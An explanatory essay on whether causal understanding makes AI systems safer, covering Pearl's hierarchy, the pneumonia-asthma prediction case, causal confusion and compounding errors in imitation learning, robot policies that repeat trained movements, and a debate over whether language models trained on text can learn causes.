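# Does causal understanding make AI systems safer, and does learning from failures make them more robust?

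## What it means for a machine to know causes and not only correlations

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve by fitting patterns in data. Many of those patterns are correlations, meaning that two things tend to occur together, so one helps to predict the other. Even a correlation that predicts well can mislead anyone who acts on it, because the action may change the conditions that produced it. Researchers who work on causality in AI study what a system needs beyond correlations to choose actions well, especially in situations that differ from its training data. This matters to AI safety researchers because they want systems to keep behaving well in situations where nobody has tested them.

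The usual example comes from a mid-1990s project, spanning several institutions, that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

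The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset, their AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks patients who die above patients who survive, was 0.86, against 0.77 for a simpler statistical method. The project still did not use the networks on patients, because its members knew how to fix the asthma error but could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, interpretable model on 9,847 of the old cases, the asthma pattern reappeared, and chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to protect people. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found such patterns in newer records too. In three intensive-care datasets covering three decades, patients with dangerously high blood sodium died less often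 than patients with mildly raised sodium, apparently because doctors treated the severe cases more aggressively.

The intensive-care explanation rests on medical judgement. In another account from the project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors called this explanation probable and suggested that people with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. These may not be the only reasons. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 people with severe sepsis, a different illness, and reports that 16.0% of those with stable asthma died in intensive care, compared with 24.8% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care cannot explain this difference, because all the patients were already there, but only 125 of them had stable asthma.

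### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma and 10% of those without asthma would die without intensive care. Hospitals send every asthma patient to intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5%, and give the others ordinary treatment. The records then show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. A model that fits these records ranks asthma patients as the safer group, which correctly describes the records. But if a hospital uses this ranking to send asthma patients home, 20% of them die.

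Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions about such a case into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The lowest level, association, covers questions about which things tend to occur together. It is written P(Y|X), the probability of Y among cases where X holds. In the example, P(death|asthma) is 5%.

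Intervention comes next. It means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it, and the notation becomes P(Y|do(X)). Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain (an example from Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*). For asthma patients, the probability of death given do(send home) is 20%.

Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his hierarchy. These are questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient with asthma who survived after going to intensive care would have died at home.

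Pearl's central point is that information from a lower level generally cannot answer a question from a higher one. The invented hospital never sent an asthma patient home, so it cannot learn the 20% death rate at home from its records, however many it has. A trial that randomly assigned asthma patients to home or intensive care would reveal both that rate and the 5% death rate in intensive care. But it would only partly answer the counterfactual question. Among patients who survive intensive care, anywhere from about 16% to 21% would have died at home, depending on how many of those who die in intensive care would have lived at home.

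### Causal graphs and confounders

A causal model estimates the effect of an action by combining records with assumptions about what influences what, drawn as a graph. In the pneumonia case, arrows run from asthma to death, from asthma to intensive care, and from intensive care to death. Each variable's value depends on the variables that point to it and on chance. To work out the effect of an intervention, one erases the arrows into the chosen variable, fixes its value, and leaves everything else alone. For example, to model sending asthma patients home, one erases the arrow from asthma to intensive care and sets intensive care to "no". The arrow from asthma to death remains, so asthma still raises their risk of death.

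Many errors of this kind come from a confounder, a common cause of two variables that can make them move together even when neither affects the other. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from a model built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model predicts that one woman's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. These figures are not a reason for her to stop the medication, because past high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the risk of disease.

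Where a confounder is on record, one can correct for it. Change the invented example so that hospitals are less consistent: of 1,000 patients with asthma, 900 go to intensive care, and of 1,000 without, only 100 do. Death rates at home remain 20% and 10%, and intensive care brings everyone down to 5%. Of the 1,000 people in intensive care, 50 die. Of the 1,000 at home, 110 die, 20 of them with asthma and 90 without. The raw comparison, 5% against 11%, puts the benefit of intensive care at six percentage points. That is too low, because the patients at home are mostly the ones who were in less danger to begin with. Pearl's adjustment formula takes the death rate within each group and weights it by that group's share of the whole population:

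P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) P(z), summed over the values z of the confounder.

If everyone stayed at home, the death rate would therefore be half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15%, and the benefit is ten percentage points.

The formula needs some patients of each kind under each treatment, which the first version of the hospital did not have. It also needs the graph to be right. Pearl acknowledges that data on these three variables alone cannot confirm that asthma is the only common cause, so the answer depends on that assumption.

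### Why the data may not settle the direction

Correlations may not even reveal which way a causal arrow points. Schölkopf and colleagues use the old observation that European countries with more storks have higher birth rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all regions have many storks (X), and that birth rates are high (Y) in 80% of those regions and 20% of the rest. If storks bring babies, the share of regions with both is P(X)P(Y|X) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If babies attract storks, the calculation starts from the birth rate, which is high in half of all regions. Of those regions, 80% have many storks, so P(Y)P(X|Y) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other combinations agree as well, because both products are ways of writing the same joint probability P(X,Y). A third variable that affects both storks and birth rates, such as economic development, can produce the same probabilities.

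The three graphs predict different results only when somebody intervenes. If somebody brought storks to every region, the share of regions with high birth rates would rise to 80% if storks bring babies, but stay at 50% under either of the other explanations. With more variables, patterns in the data can rule out some graphs, but often several remain.

### What happens when conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it handles in use. The case for causal models rests largely on the idea that small shifts usually alter only a few of the causal mechanisms that produce the data. Only the corresponding parts of a causal model would then need correcting, while a purely statistical model could go wrong everywhere. Schölkopf and colleagues, who propose this as a hypothesis, give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland.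 The stations are at different heights in the two countries, so the overall pattern of altitudes and temperatures differs. Altitude lowers temperature by almost the same physical process in both, so a model that predicts temperature from altitude should carry over. A model that predicts altitude from temperature should not, because it also depends on where the stations were placed.

In the pneumonia case, using the model causes the shift. Its predictions hold for what van Geloven and colleagues call risk "under current care", and a hospital that acts on them changes the care. The harm would show up as bad predictions for the asthma patients, who would die at four times the predicted rate. But a model can cause harm and still predict well, so checking accuracy after deployment does not replace checking what the deployment changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling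 prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical clinic that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have short predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, and the model then separates long survivors from short ones even better than before. The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting where the clinic used to treat either everyone or no one.

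### How systems learn

Much of the debate is about how a system gets its data. A program trained on a fixed dataset predicts the missing part of each example, such as a patient's outcome or the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the program to reduce its errors. This learning is passive because other people gathered the data, and the program gets no information about what a different action would have led to. The pneumonia models learned this way, and so do language models in their first and largest stage of training.

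In imitation learning, a system learns from demonstrations to produce the action that an expert took in each situation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary prediction of the expert's action. A program that copied the doctors of the 1990s would have served asthma patients well, since it would have sent them to intensive care. But it would have had no information about why the doctors did this, and so no basis for deciding what to do when intensive care was full. A system trained this way can also develop causal confusion, which means it relies on a feature that accompanies the right action but does not cause it.

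In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Because it intervenes, it can collect the evidence that the invented hospital lacked. If it were free to send asthma patients home, it would soon have data on the resulting deaths. But Caruana and colleagues point out that altering patients' care to get cleaner data is usually unethical. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary prediction at Pearl's level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, a simple task in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward, at the level of intervention. Pearl told Mackenzie, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths", just short of intervention, because a chess program that has learned which moves win can infer nothing about a move it has never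 tried.

Current language models combine all three methods. They are trained first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then on tasks that return a score. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international report of that name, says that progress increasingly comes from the stages after text prediction.

### Four claims, and the people who dispute them

The view that causal understanding makes AI safer bundles together four claims:

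1. Causal models generalise better, so a system that has one will keep working after a distribution shift.
2. Imitation of successful behaviour is brittle and breaks in unfamiliar or hostile situations.
3. Failures and experiments cure the brittleness, because they show a system what happens when things go differently.
4. The resulting system is safer, and not only more capable.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The pneumonia case supports the claim about generalisation, at least for one change in hospital policy. It gives little support to the claim about imitation, since a copy of the doctors would have made the right decision. Experiments would have corrected the asthma error, but patients would have died. The case also doesn't show that causal knowledge makes a system safe, because a correct model of what intensive care does for asthma patients is equally useful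 to a hospital that wants to save them and to one that wants to cut costs at their expense.

Pearl, the most forceful advocate of causal models, wrote in 2018 that robustness to changed conditions "requires a causal model of the environment" and that no amount of passive observation can reveal the effects of interventions. *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, co-written by Bernhard Schölkopf and Yoshua Bengio, makes a more cautious case. It describes causal knowledge as the kind that holds beyond the training data, but its comparison of types of model puts a question mark against whether causal models can be learned from data. A camera records pixels, not variables such as "asthma", and the paper treats finding suitable variables as a central unsolved problem. Later theoretical work strengthened the case for causal models by proving that sufficiently robust agents must have learned one.

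None of this commits them to the claim that causal understanding makes AI systems safer. Pearl expects that machines which choose their own experiments and revise their own theories will eventually outdo human scientists, and he told Mackenzie that he does not know how anyone would control such machines.

Sceptics answer that data can carry causal information without any graph. Text is the clearest example, because people have already worked out many causes and written them down. Pearl conceded to Mackenzie that his limits on what the lowest level can answer "do not hold anymore because the data is text". Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI* reports that Emre Kiciman of Microsoft Research and colleagues found that language models produced correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks and 86% on harder ones. Pearl still held in 2023 that ChatGPT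 had no causal model of its own. He said it could be coaxed into solving his puzzle about a firing squad, but would need coaxing again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. The systems he was judging were far weaker than today's.

*At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a blog post about Pearl's position, extends the sceptical argument beyond text. It argues that records of what people knew, decided and did already contain some information about causes, because those people acted on their own understanding of causes. The pneumonia records are an example. They showed fewer deaths among asthma patients, but doctors had rushed those patients to intensive care because they thought asthma was dangerous. A program that learned from the intensive care admissions as well as the deaths would have had a clue that the rule was wrong.

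## Imitators that copy the wrong cue

Copying the doctors would have worked for the asthma patients, but copying is less reliable when the learner's input also contains traces of what the expert has just done. The standard example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning from recordings of a human driver. One receives camera images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the human's actions accurately on the recordings, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road.

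The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so the light predicts braking almost perfectly, and it is easier to detect than a pedestrian. The first network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. In Pearl's notation, P(brake|light on) is close to one in the recordings. P(brake|do(light on)) is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking, because switching the light on by hand would not make a human driver brake.

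### Five tasks with one extra input

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two clones with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One clone also received the previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit in the corner of the Atari screen. The other received random noise in place of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary screen in the Atari games.

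Both clones predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. When they acted on their own, the clone without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The clone with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better than the other clone but scored lower, so choosing the clone with the better held-out predictions, as is usual, would have meant choosing the worse player.

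The same pattern appears in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, whose results de Haan and colleagues reprint. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not. But it drove little more than half as far, with 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3, and 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The ranges for collisions overlap, but the policy that received the recent path did worse on every driving measure.

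Past observations can show a driving policy how fast other cars are moving, which a single image does not, but they also reveal the policy's last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for what results, which is that the policy repeats what it has just done. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe the closely related inertia problem. A policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and so may never pull away.

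### Finding the right cue by intervening

The demonstrations alone could not show which inputs mattered. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two variables the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A common way to find causes from passive data is to check whether a variable still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. None of the three carried more than 0.03 bits, because the current state followed almost entirely from the previous step, so the method would have identified no causes of the expert's actions.

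De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment. Each of the n separate variables in the input either influences the expert or does not, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. MountainCar with the extra input has three variables, so it has eight graphs. A string G of ones and zeros describes each graph, with a one for every variable that counts as a cause.

The first stage trains a single network to act under any of these graphs. At each training step, the program draws a random G, sets the variables that G marks with 0 to zero, and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining variables and G. The policy is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where ⊙ multiplies X and G item by item.

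The second stage looks for the right G, in one of two ways:

- **By execution.** The program picks a graph, runs the policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear model then estimates how much each variable adds to or takes from the reward, and the program tries promising graphs more often.
- **By expert query.** The program collects situations by running a mixture of the policies, selects those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then favours the graphs whose policies match the answers.

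On MountainCar and Hopper, execution found the correct graph and nearly closed the gap between the two clones within tens of episodes. It closed the gap entirely on Pong and UpNDown and narrowed the gap on Enduro. Expert queries worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games.

These results depend on inputs that correspond to separate variables. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to train another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's three variables, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). Besides demonstrations to imitate, the remedy also needs either a reward or an expert who answers questions.

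Later methods relax these demands, but they have other limitations. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the starting state of the demonstrations. Their program hides an observation unless some part of the starting state is statistically linked both to it and to the expert's later actions. This needs no rewards or expert queries, but they tried it on only two simple control tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents* describes a training method that works on six control tasks but helps little when the input is images. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human expert was looking, which helps with misleading objects in an image but is not designed for the copycat problem. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes another fix, which removes the car's past positions from half the training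 examples. De Haan and colleagues tried a version of this and found that it helped less than their own search.

### How small errors compound

Cloning has an older problem, which can arise even when a policy relies on the right features. The clone trains only on situations the expert reached. One mistake can take it into a situation the expert never reached, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

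Suppose a clone picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the expert's situations, and a task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the clone would make eT mistakes on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case as eT². For e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT is 1 mistake and eT² is 100. The worst case occurs if the clone always errs on the first step and never recovers. Its error rate on the expert's situations is still only 1%, because it would have handled the other 99 correctly.

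A milder example, due to Kääriäinen, is a program that predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as the input for the next. One error makes the later predictions wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2,

or about 29 with the same figures.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with an ordinary clone of the expert and lets the clone act. The expert then labels each situation the clone reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new clone on everything collected so far, and repeats the process.

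The extra cost is then roughly uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. u is small on a wide, empty road, because the expert can steer back. It can be as large as T beside a cliff, where the guarantee is no better than for cloning. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the extra cost in the example falls to about one mistake plus a constant. But e is now the error rate in the situations the clone itself gets into, and keeping that at 1% may be harder.

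DAgger would also correct the brake-light driver, because the expert would label scenes in which a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off. But it doesn't identify the misleading variable, so it needs many expert labels. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, it needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a clone trained without the extra input.

### Causal confusion or feedback?

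DAgger fixes both problems, which suggests that they may be the same problem. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, including Bagnell, one of DAgger's inventors, argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that they are. In their account, a clone relies on its last action because that action predicts the next one well. When the clone makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of its next input and leads to another. They call this a covariate shift, a change in the inputs a system receives, driven here by feedback from the clone's own actions.

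Their main objection to the causal diagnosis is that no confounder is hidden from the learner. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, but the learner receives both. By Pearl's definition, the situation s and the action a are confounded only if P(a|do(s)) differs from P(a|s). If s includes everything the expert acts on, the two probabilities are equal. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert, cloning would recover the expert's policy whether or not the image included a brake light.

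Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did well on common benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and −107.8 on MountainCar against −99.6. They add that when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and other kinds of model, the weak results became reasonable. The benchmark scores show that these tasks are easy to clone, but not that a clone would ignore an added copy of its last action.

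The disagreement is partly about terminology. The light is confounded with braking when considered alone, because the driver's earlier decision to brake causes both, but not when considered with the rest of the image, which also shows the pedestrian. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) fits both accounts into one framework by treating the misleading correlation as if a hidden confounder had produced it.

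The accounts differ on what more data would achieve, so an experiment could distinguish them. One group of clones would train on growing numbers of ordinary demonstrations. A second would train on demonstrations in which the cause appears without the cue, such as a pedestrian in the road with the light off, or the cue without the cause, such as a lit light and an empty road. If the second group learned to drive well with the light still in its input, the failure came from gaps in the data. For comparison, a third group would lack information the expert used, such as Pfrommer and colleagues' example of a horn that the driver hears but the car's cameras cannot record. Spencer and colleagues agree that in such a case the failure would persist even with unlimited data.

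De Haan and colleagues' curves are only a partial test, because the researchers added more demonstrations of the same kind. Some clones with the extra input caught up with those without it, and others did not.

### Robots that repeat familiar movements

Recent work on robot arms tests the question in far larger networks. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay on the table during training. A standard imitation method, ACT, succeeded in 89% of trials with the irrelevant cubes present and 23% without them. Their version, Causal-ACT, which adds de Haan and colleagues' search over graphs, succeeded in 82% of trials without the irrelevant cubes.

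The policy's own feedback cannot explain this failure, since the researchers removed the cubes, but it may not be causal confusion either. The cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, so they could predict the expert's action only indirectly, for instance when an arm covered one of them. The policy may have failed simply because an empty table was unfamiliar. Varying the number, colour and position of the cubes in the demonstrations raised ordinary ACT to 91%, slightly above Causal-ACT, although this took more varied data. When only the colours and positions varied and every training scene had six cubes, ACT reached just 34%.

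Other robots fail when a person asks for something new. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 on four sets of ten simulated tasks. Average success rates were as follows:

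| Change from training | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 92% |
| Objects look different | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | 27% | 1% |
| Instruction asks for a different task | 26% | 20% |

The old movement is still correct after the first two changes, and the robots cope well. The last two changes require a different movement. These tasks were feasible. On one set of changed instructions where π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time, a scripted program with access to the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 trials.

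The researchers then labelled 381 of π0.5's attempts at modified tasks by what the robot did. In 69%, it carried out a movement from training, usually the original task but sometimes a different one. Only 4% were incoherent. When two objects swapped places, the robot often took whichever one now stood in the old spot. In nine trials the researchers also moved the object in the old spot by 10 centimetres, and each time the robot followed it to its new position. Chen and colleagues call this failure instruction-action binding. The instruction selects a familiar movement, and the robot uses vision only to adjust that movement, not to choose the object.

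Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the opposite explanation for similar failures in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They argue that the robot selects its movement based on the scene and neglects the instruction. Without any instruction, π0.5 still completed 52% of its ordinary tasks. When they gave it a new instruction in a familiar scene, it completed the new task 13% of the time and the old one 61%. Removing the old task's object from the scene raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%.

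The two explanations are compatible if a robot relies on whichever cue was sufficient in training. In most of the task sets, the scene alone identifies the task. In one set, all ten tasks share a scene, and π0.5's success rate without an instruction drops to 10%. Chen and colleagues found that changing the instructions in that set often made the robot perform another task from training, which would not happen if it ignored language.

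Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one that would settle the dispute over diagnosis. More of the same data did not help much. As they increased the share of the original demonstrations from 25% to 100%, success on every set of swapped or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar ones. They then added demonstrations in which a different scene meant the same instruction required a different movement, and trained on matched pairs. Average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, they spread the same total of 400 demonstrations over four layouts instead of one and again used matched pairs. Success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

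This favours Spencer and colleagues' view that the data had gaps. It also fits the causal view, because the researchers filled the gaps by intervening, holding the instruction fixed while they rearranged the scene. But the repair was narrow. In one set of tasks, the training data varied the destination's position in the scene, but every instruction said to pick up a bowl. After this training, the robot mostly stopped going to the old destination when the instruction gave a new one, but it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named something else.

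### A shortcut that more data does not remove

In one design, no choice of data discourages the shortcut. Guo and colleagues leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to correct its actions. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the small network learns from the difference between the operator's action, a_h, and the large model's proposed action, a_b. Giving the small network a_b as an input seems sensible, since that is the action it is meant to correct.

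Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose of learning a correction. The correction Δ has training error Δ − (a_h − a_b), which equals (a_b + Δ) − a_h, the error of a policy that imitates the operator directly. If a_b is among the inputs, every such policy corresponds to exactly one correction, so the two training problems have the same solutions for any training set. The small network can cancel the large model's contribution by including −a_b in its output, and try to learn the operator's whole action from scratch.

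In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. The small network's corrections raised this to 95% when the network did not receive a_b and lowered it to 40% when it did, so the learner did better with less information, as in the masked dashboard example.

The theorem shows that the small network has to learn the whole task, but not that it must learn it badly. The harm comes from having a small network learn the whole task from only a few interventions, so more data could reduce the harm even though the shortcut would remain. The proof also requires a_b to be part of the target as well as an input. A brake light is not part of the driver's action, so a network that follows the light would be penalised on demonstrations where the light and the pedestrian indicate different actions.

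## Whether prediction from fixed data can teach causes

The robot arms improved when researchers rearranged the scenes in the training data. Developers of language models cannot rearrange the world that their text describes, but they can collect more text. According to the scaling hypothesis, larger networks that learn to predict more data will become generally competent, perhaps with a little extra training at the end. In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers argued that causal confusion might prevent this however much data the developers collected.

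They start from the fact that a network trained to predict learns to use any correlation that reduces its error, causal or not. If the data leave out an important cause, even the best possible predictor has to rely on whatever correlates with that cause. Developers then deploy the model in settings where its own actions create situations the data never covered, and the correlations may fail there. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. Asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, it drew a red sign in eight of ten pictures, possibly because nearly all the stop signs in its training data were red.

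### Shorts, ice cream and sun

The least obvious premise is that more varied data would not help. The group's example is a model that observes whether people wear shorts and whether they buy ice cream, but not the weather. In the sun, 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream. Without sun, 25% do. The model learns a mixture of the two rates,

P(ice cream|shorts) = 0.90 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s),

where s is the share of shorts-wearers in the data who were in the sun. If s is 90%, the learned figure is 83.5%. If s is 30%, it is 44.5%.

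Each figure is correct only for the town that supplied the data. Pooling equal numbers of shorts-wearers from both towns gives 64%, which is 19.5 percentage points off in each. More data of the same mixture only makes the 64% estimate more precise. To predict well in a particular town, the model needs training data with that town's share of sun, or labels showing which town each example came from.

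The group's formula mistakenly weights the two rates by P(Z), the share of the time that the sun shines. The correct weight is P(Z|X=1), the share of shorts-wearers who are in the sun. These differ because people mostly wear shorts in good weather. Suppose that half of all days are sunny, and that people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. Then s is 80% and the model learns 77%, whereas weighting by P(Z) gives 57.5%. The conclusion still holds, because s also changes with the climate.

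Weighting by P(Z) is Pearl's adjustment formula, so the 57.5% is P(ice cream|do(shorts)), the rate if everyone had to wear shorts in all weathers. If clothing has no effect on appetite, the rate would also be 57.5% with nobody wearing shorts.

The example combines two failures. The 77% figure no longer holds when the climate changes. Separately, a shop would be wrong to conclude from the figure that handing out free shorts will sell more ice cream, even if the climate stays the same. A causal model prevents only the shop's mistake. The group acknowledged that such a model might still predict purchases badly, because it has no information about the weather either.

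### When a model's actions become its evidence

A language model can also go wrong because its own words become part of its input. Suppose half of all patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to exactly these patients, based on a test, but the records leave out the test. A model trained on these records will prescribe antibiotics to a random half of patients. It will also learn that every patient on antibiotics had a bacterial infection, so after prescribing the drug, it will describe a bacterial infection with complete confidence. P(infection|antibiotics) is 100% in the records, but when the model chooses the drug itself, the probability of infection, P(infection|do(antibiotics)), is still 50%.

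*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls these errors delusions and traces them to hidden confounders, in this case the test result. More records of the same kind would not help, because this model never receives the test result, whereas the driving network's input showed both the pedestrian and the brake light.

*Shaking the foundations* proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model learns about its task only from their effects. This requires either a causal model or training in which an expert indicates what the right action would have been. A record of what experts did is not enough. The paper adds that delusions do not arise without hidden confounders and may not be much of a problem in many practical domains.

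### The objections

In 2022, critics of the scaling argument objected, among other things, that text describes causes. It contains general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. They argued that a model that learned both could make reasonable guesses about what happens when a system like itself starts to act, and that some reinforcement learning would improve those guesses. They added that people get most of their scientific knowledge from books rather than experiments. Others replied that people first learn about causes as infants, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, and that language models have no comparable early experience.

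The group granted that models would learn to imitate human discussion of causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They doubted that the ability would be robust, and were even more sceptical that a network would use what it had learned about causes from text in its internal computations.

Another objection was that a network can infer variables that nobody recorded. For example, shorts, sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall in popularity together, which suggests a common cause. Mendel inferred that something carries inherited traits long before anyone had seen a gene. The group answered that a network can hypothesise such variables but cannot confirm them from fixed data without labels or interventions, and that Mendel needed to intervene to make his discovery.

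This answer is too strong for prediction. After processing data on 20 people wearing shorts in one town, 17 of whom bought ice cream, a model has good evidence that most of them were in the sun and can adjust its forecast without a label. Long documents contain many such clues about where they come from. But these clues would not show whether giving away shorts would increase ice cream sales, so the answer holds for decisions.

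A third group of critics argued from compression. One hidden factor, the sun, explains many correlations more briefly than a long list of pairs does, so training on enough data might favour the true structure. The network might also keep the unreliable correlations, with suitable uncertainty about each. The group considered this view speculative but did not dismiss it.

The last objection was that later training could correct the model's confusion, since the model might fail at first in a new setting and then learn from its failures. The group replied that further training of the same kind, on data from the new setting, would only teach it that setting's correlations. Learning by acting there would be better, but a sudden change could cause a catastrophe before the model had time to adapt. They called this the most important and most uncertain point in the debate. One piece of evidence already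 favoured the critics. Some networks that rely on misleading cues have also learned the right features, and retraining only their last layer is enough to make them use those features.

### Causal parrots

If language models get their causal knowledge from text, they may only be repeating it, as *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues. When many documents state that altitude lowers temperature, the causal fact is a pattern in the words, and a model can reproduce it by association alone. The paper uses the term "meta SCM" (meta structural causal model) for a causal model whose variables encode facts about other causal models. It conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly only when such facts were in their training text, and it found that the models of the time were unreliable even at reciting those facts.

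Memorisation could explain high scores on questions about familiar causes, such as the 97% on basic tasks that Kiciman and colleagues reported. A fair test therefore needs causal relations that no text contains. Researchers can invent new ones for every trial, or train a network from scratch on data whose structure they know. They can also withhold the name of the quantity they ask about, which makes a memorised formula harder to apply.

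### Learning to experiment by imitation

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) directly tests what passive learning can achieve, using invented causal relations. In the simplest task, a program generates a new causal graph of five variables, A to E, for every episode. The agent first has enough steps to intervene on each variable once and see what changes. It is then told to make one variable as large as possible.

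In the demonstrations, an expert program intervened on every variable in turn, worked out the causal graph and chose the best action. The agent learned from these by behaviour cloning alone and never acted during training. In every training episode, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D, so an agent that had memorised the training graphs would look for it among the other variables.

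The cloned agent earned close to the best possible reward on the new graphs. Simpler strategies could also earn some of that reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four such strategies. One repeated whichever action had produced the highest value of the target, another chose the intervention that had changed the target most, and the other two used only correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched those of any simpler strategy. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations absent from training.

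A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these properties, but it wasn't told which property. It could experiment first by changing an object's features. During training, Lampinen and colleagues also had the agent predict short written explanations, such as that the hidden property was shape and this object was the only square one. Agents trained without explanations learned and generalised less well.

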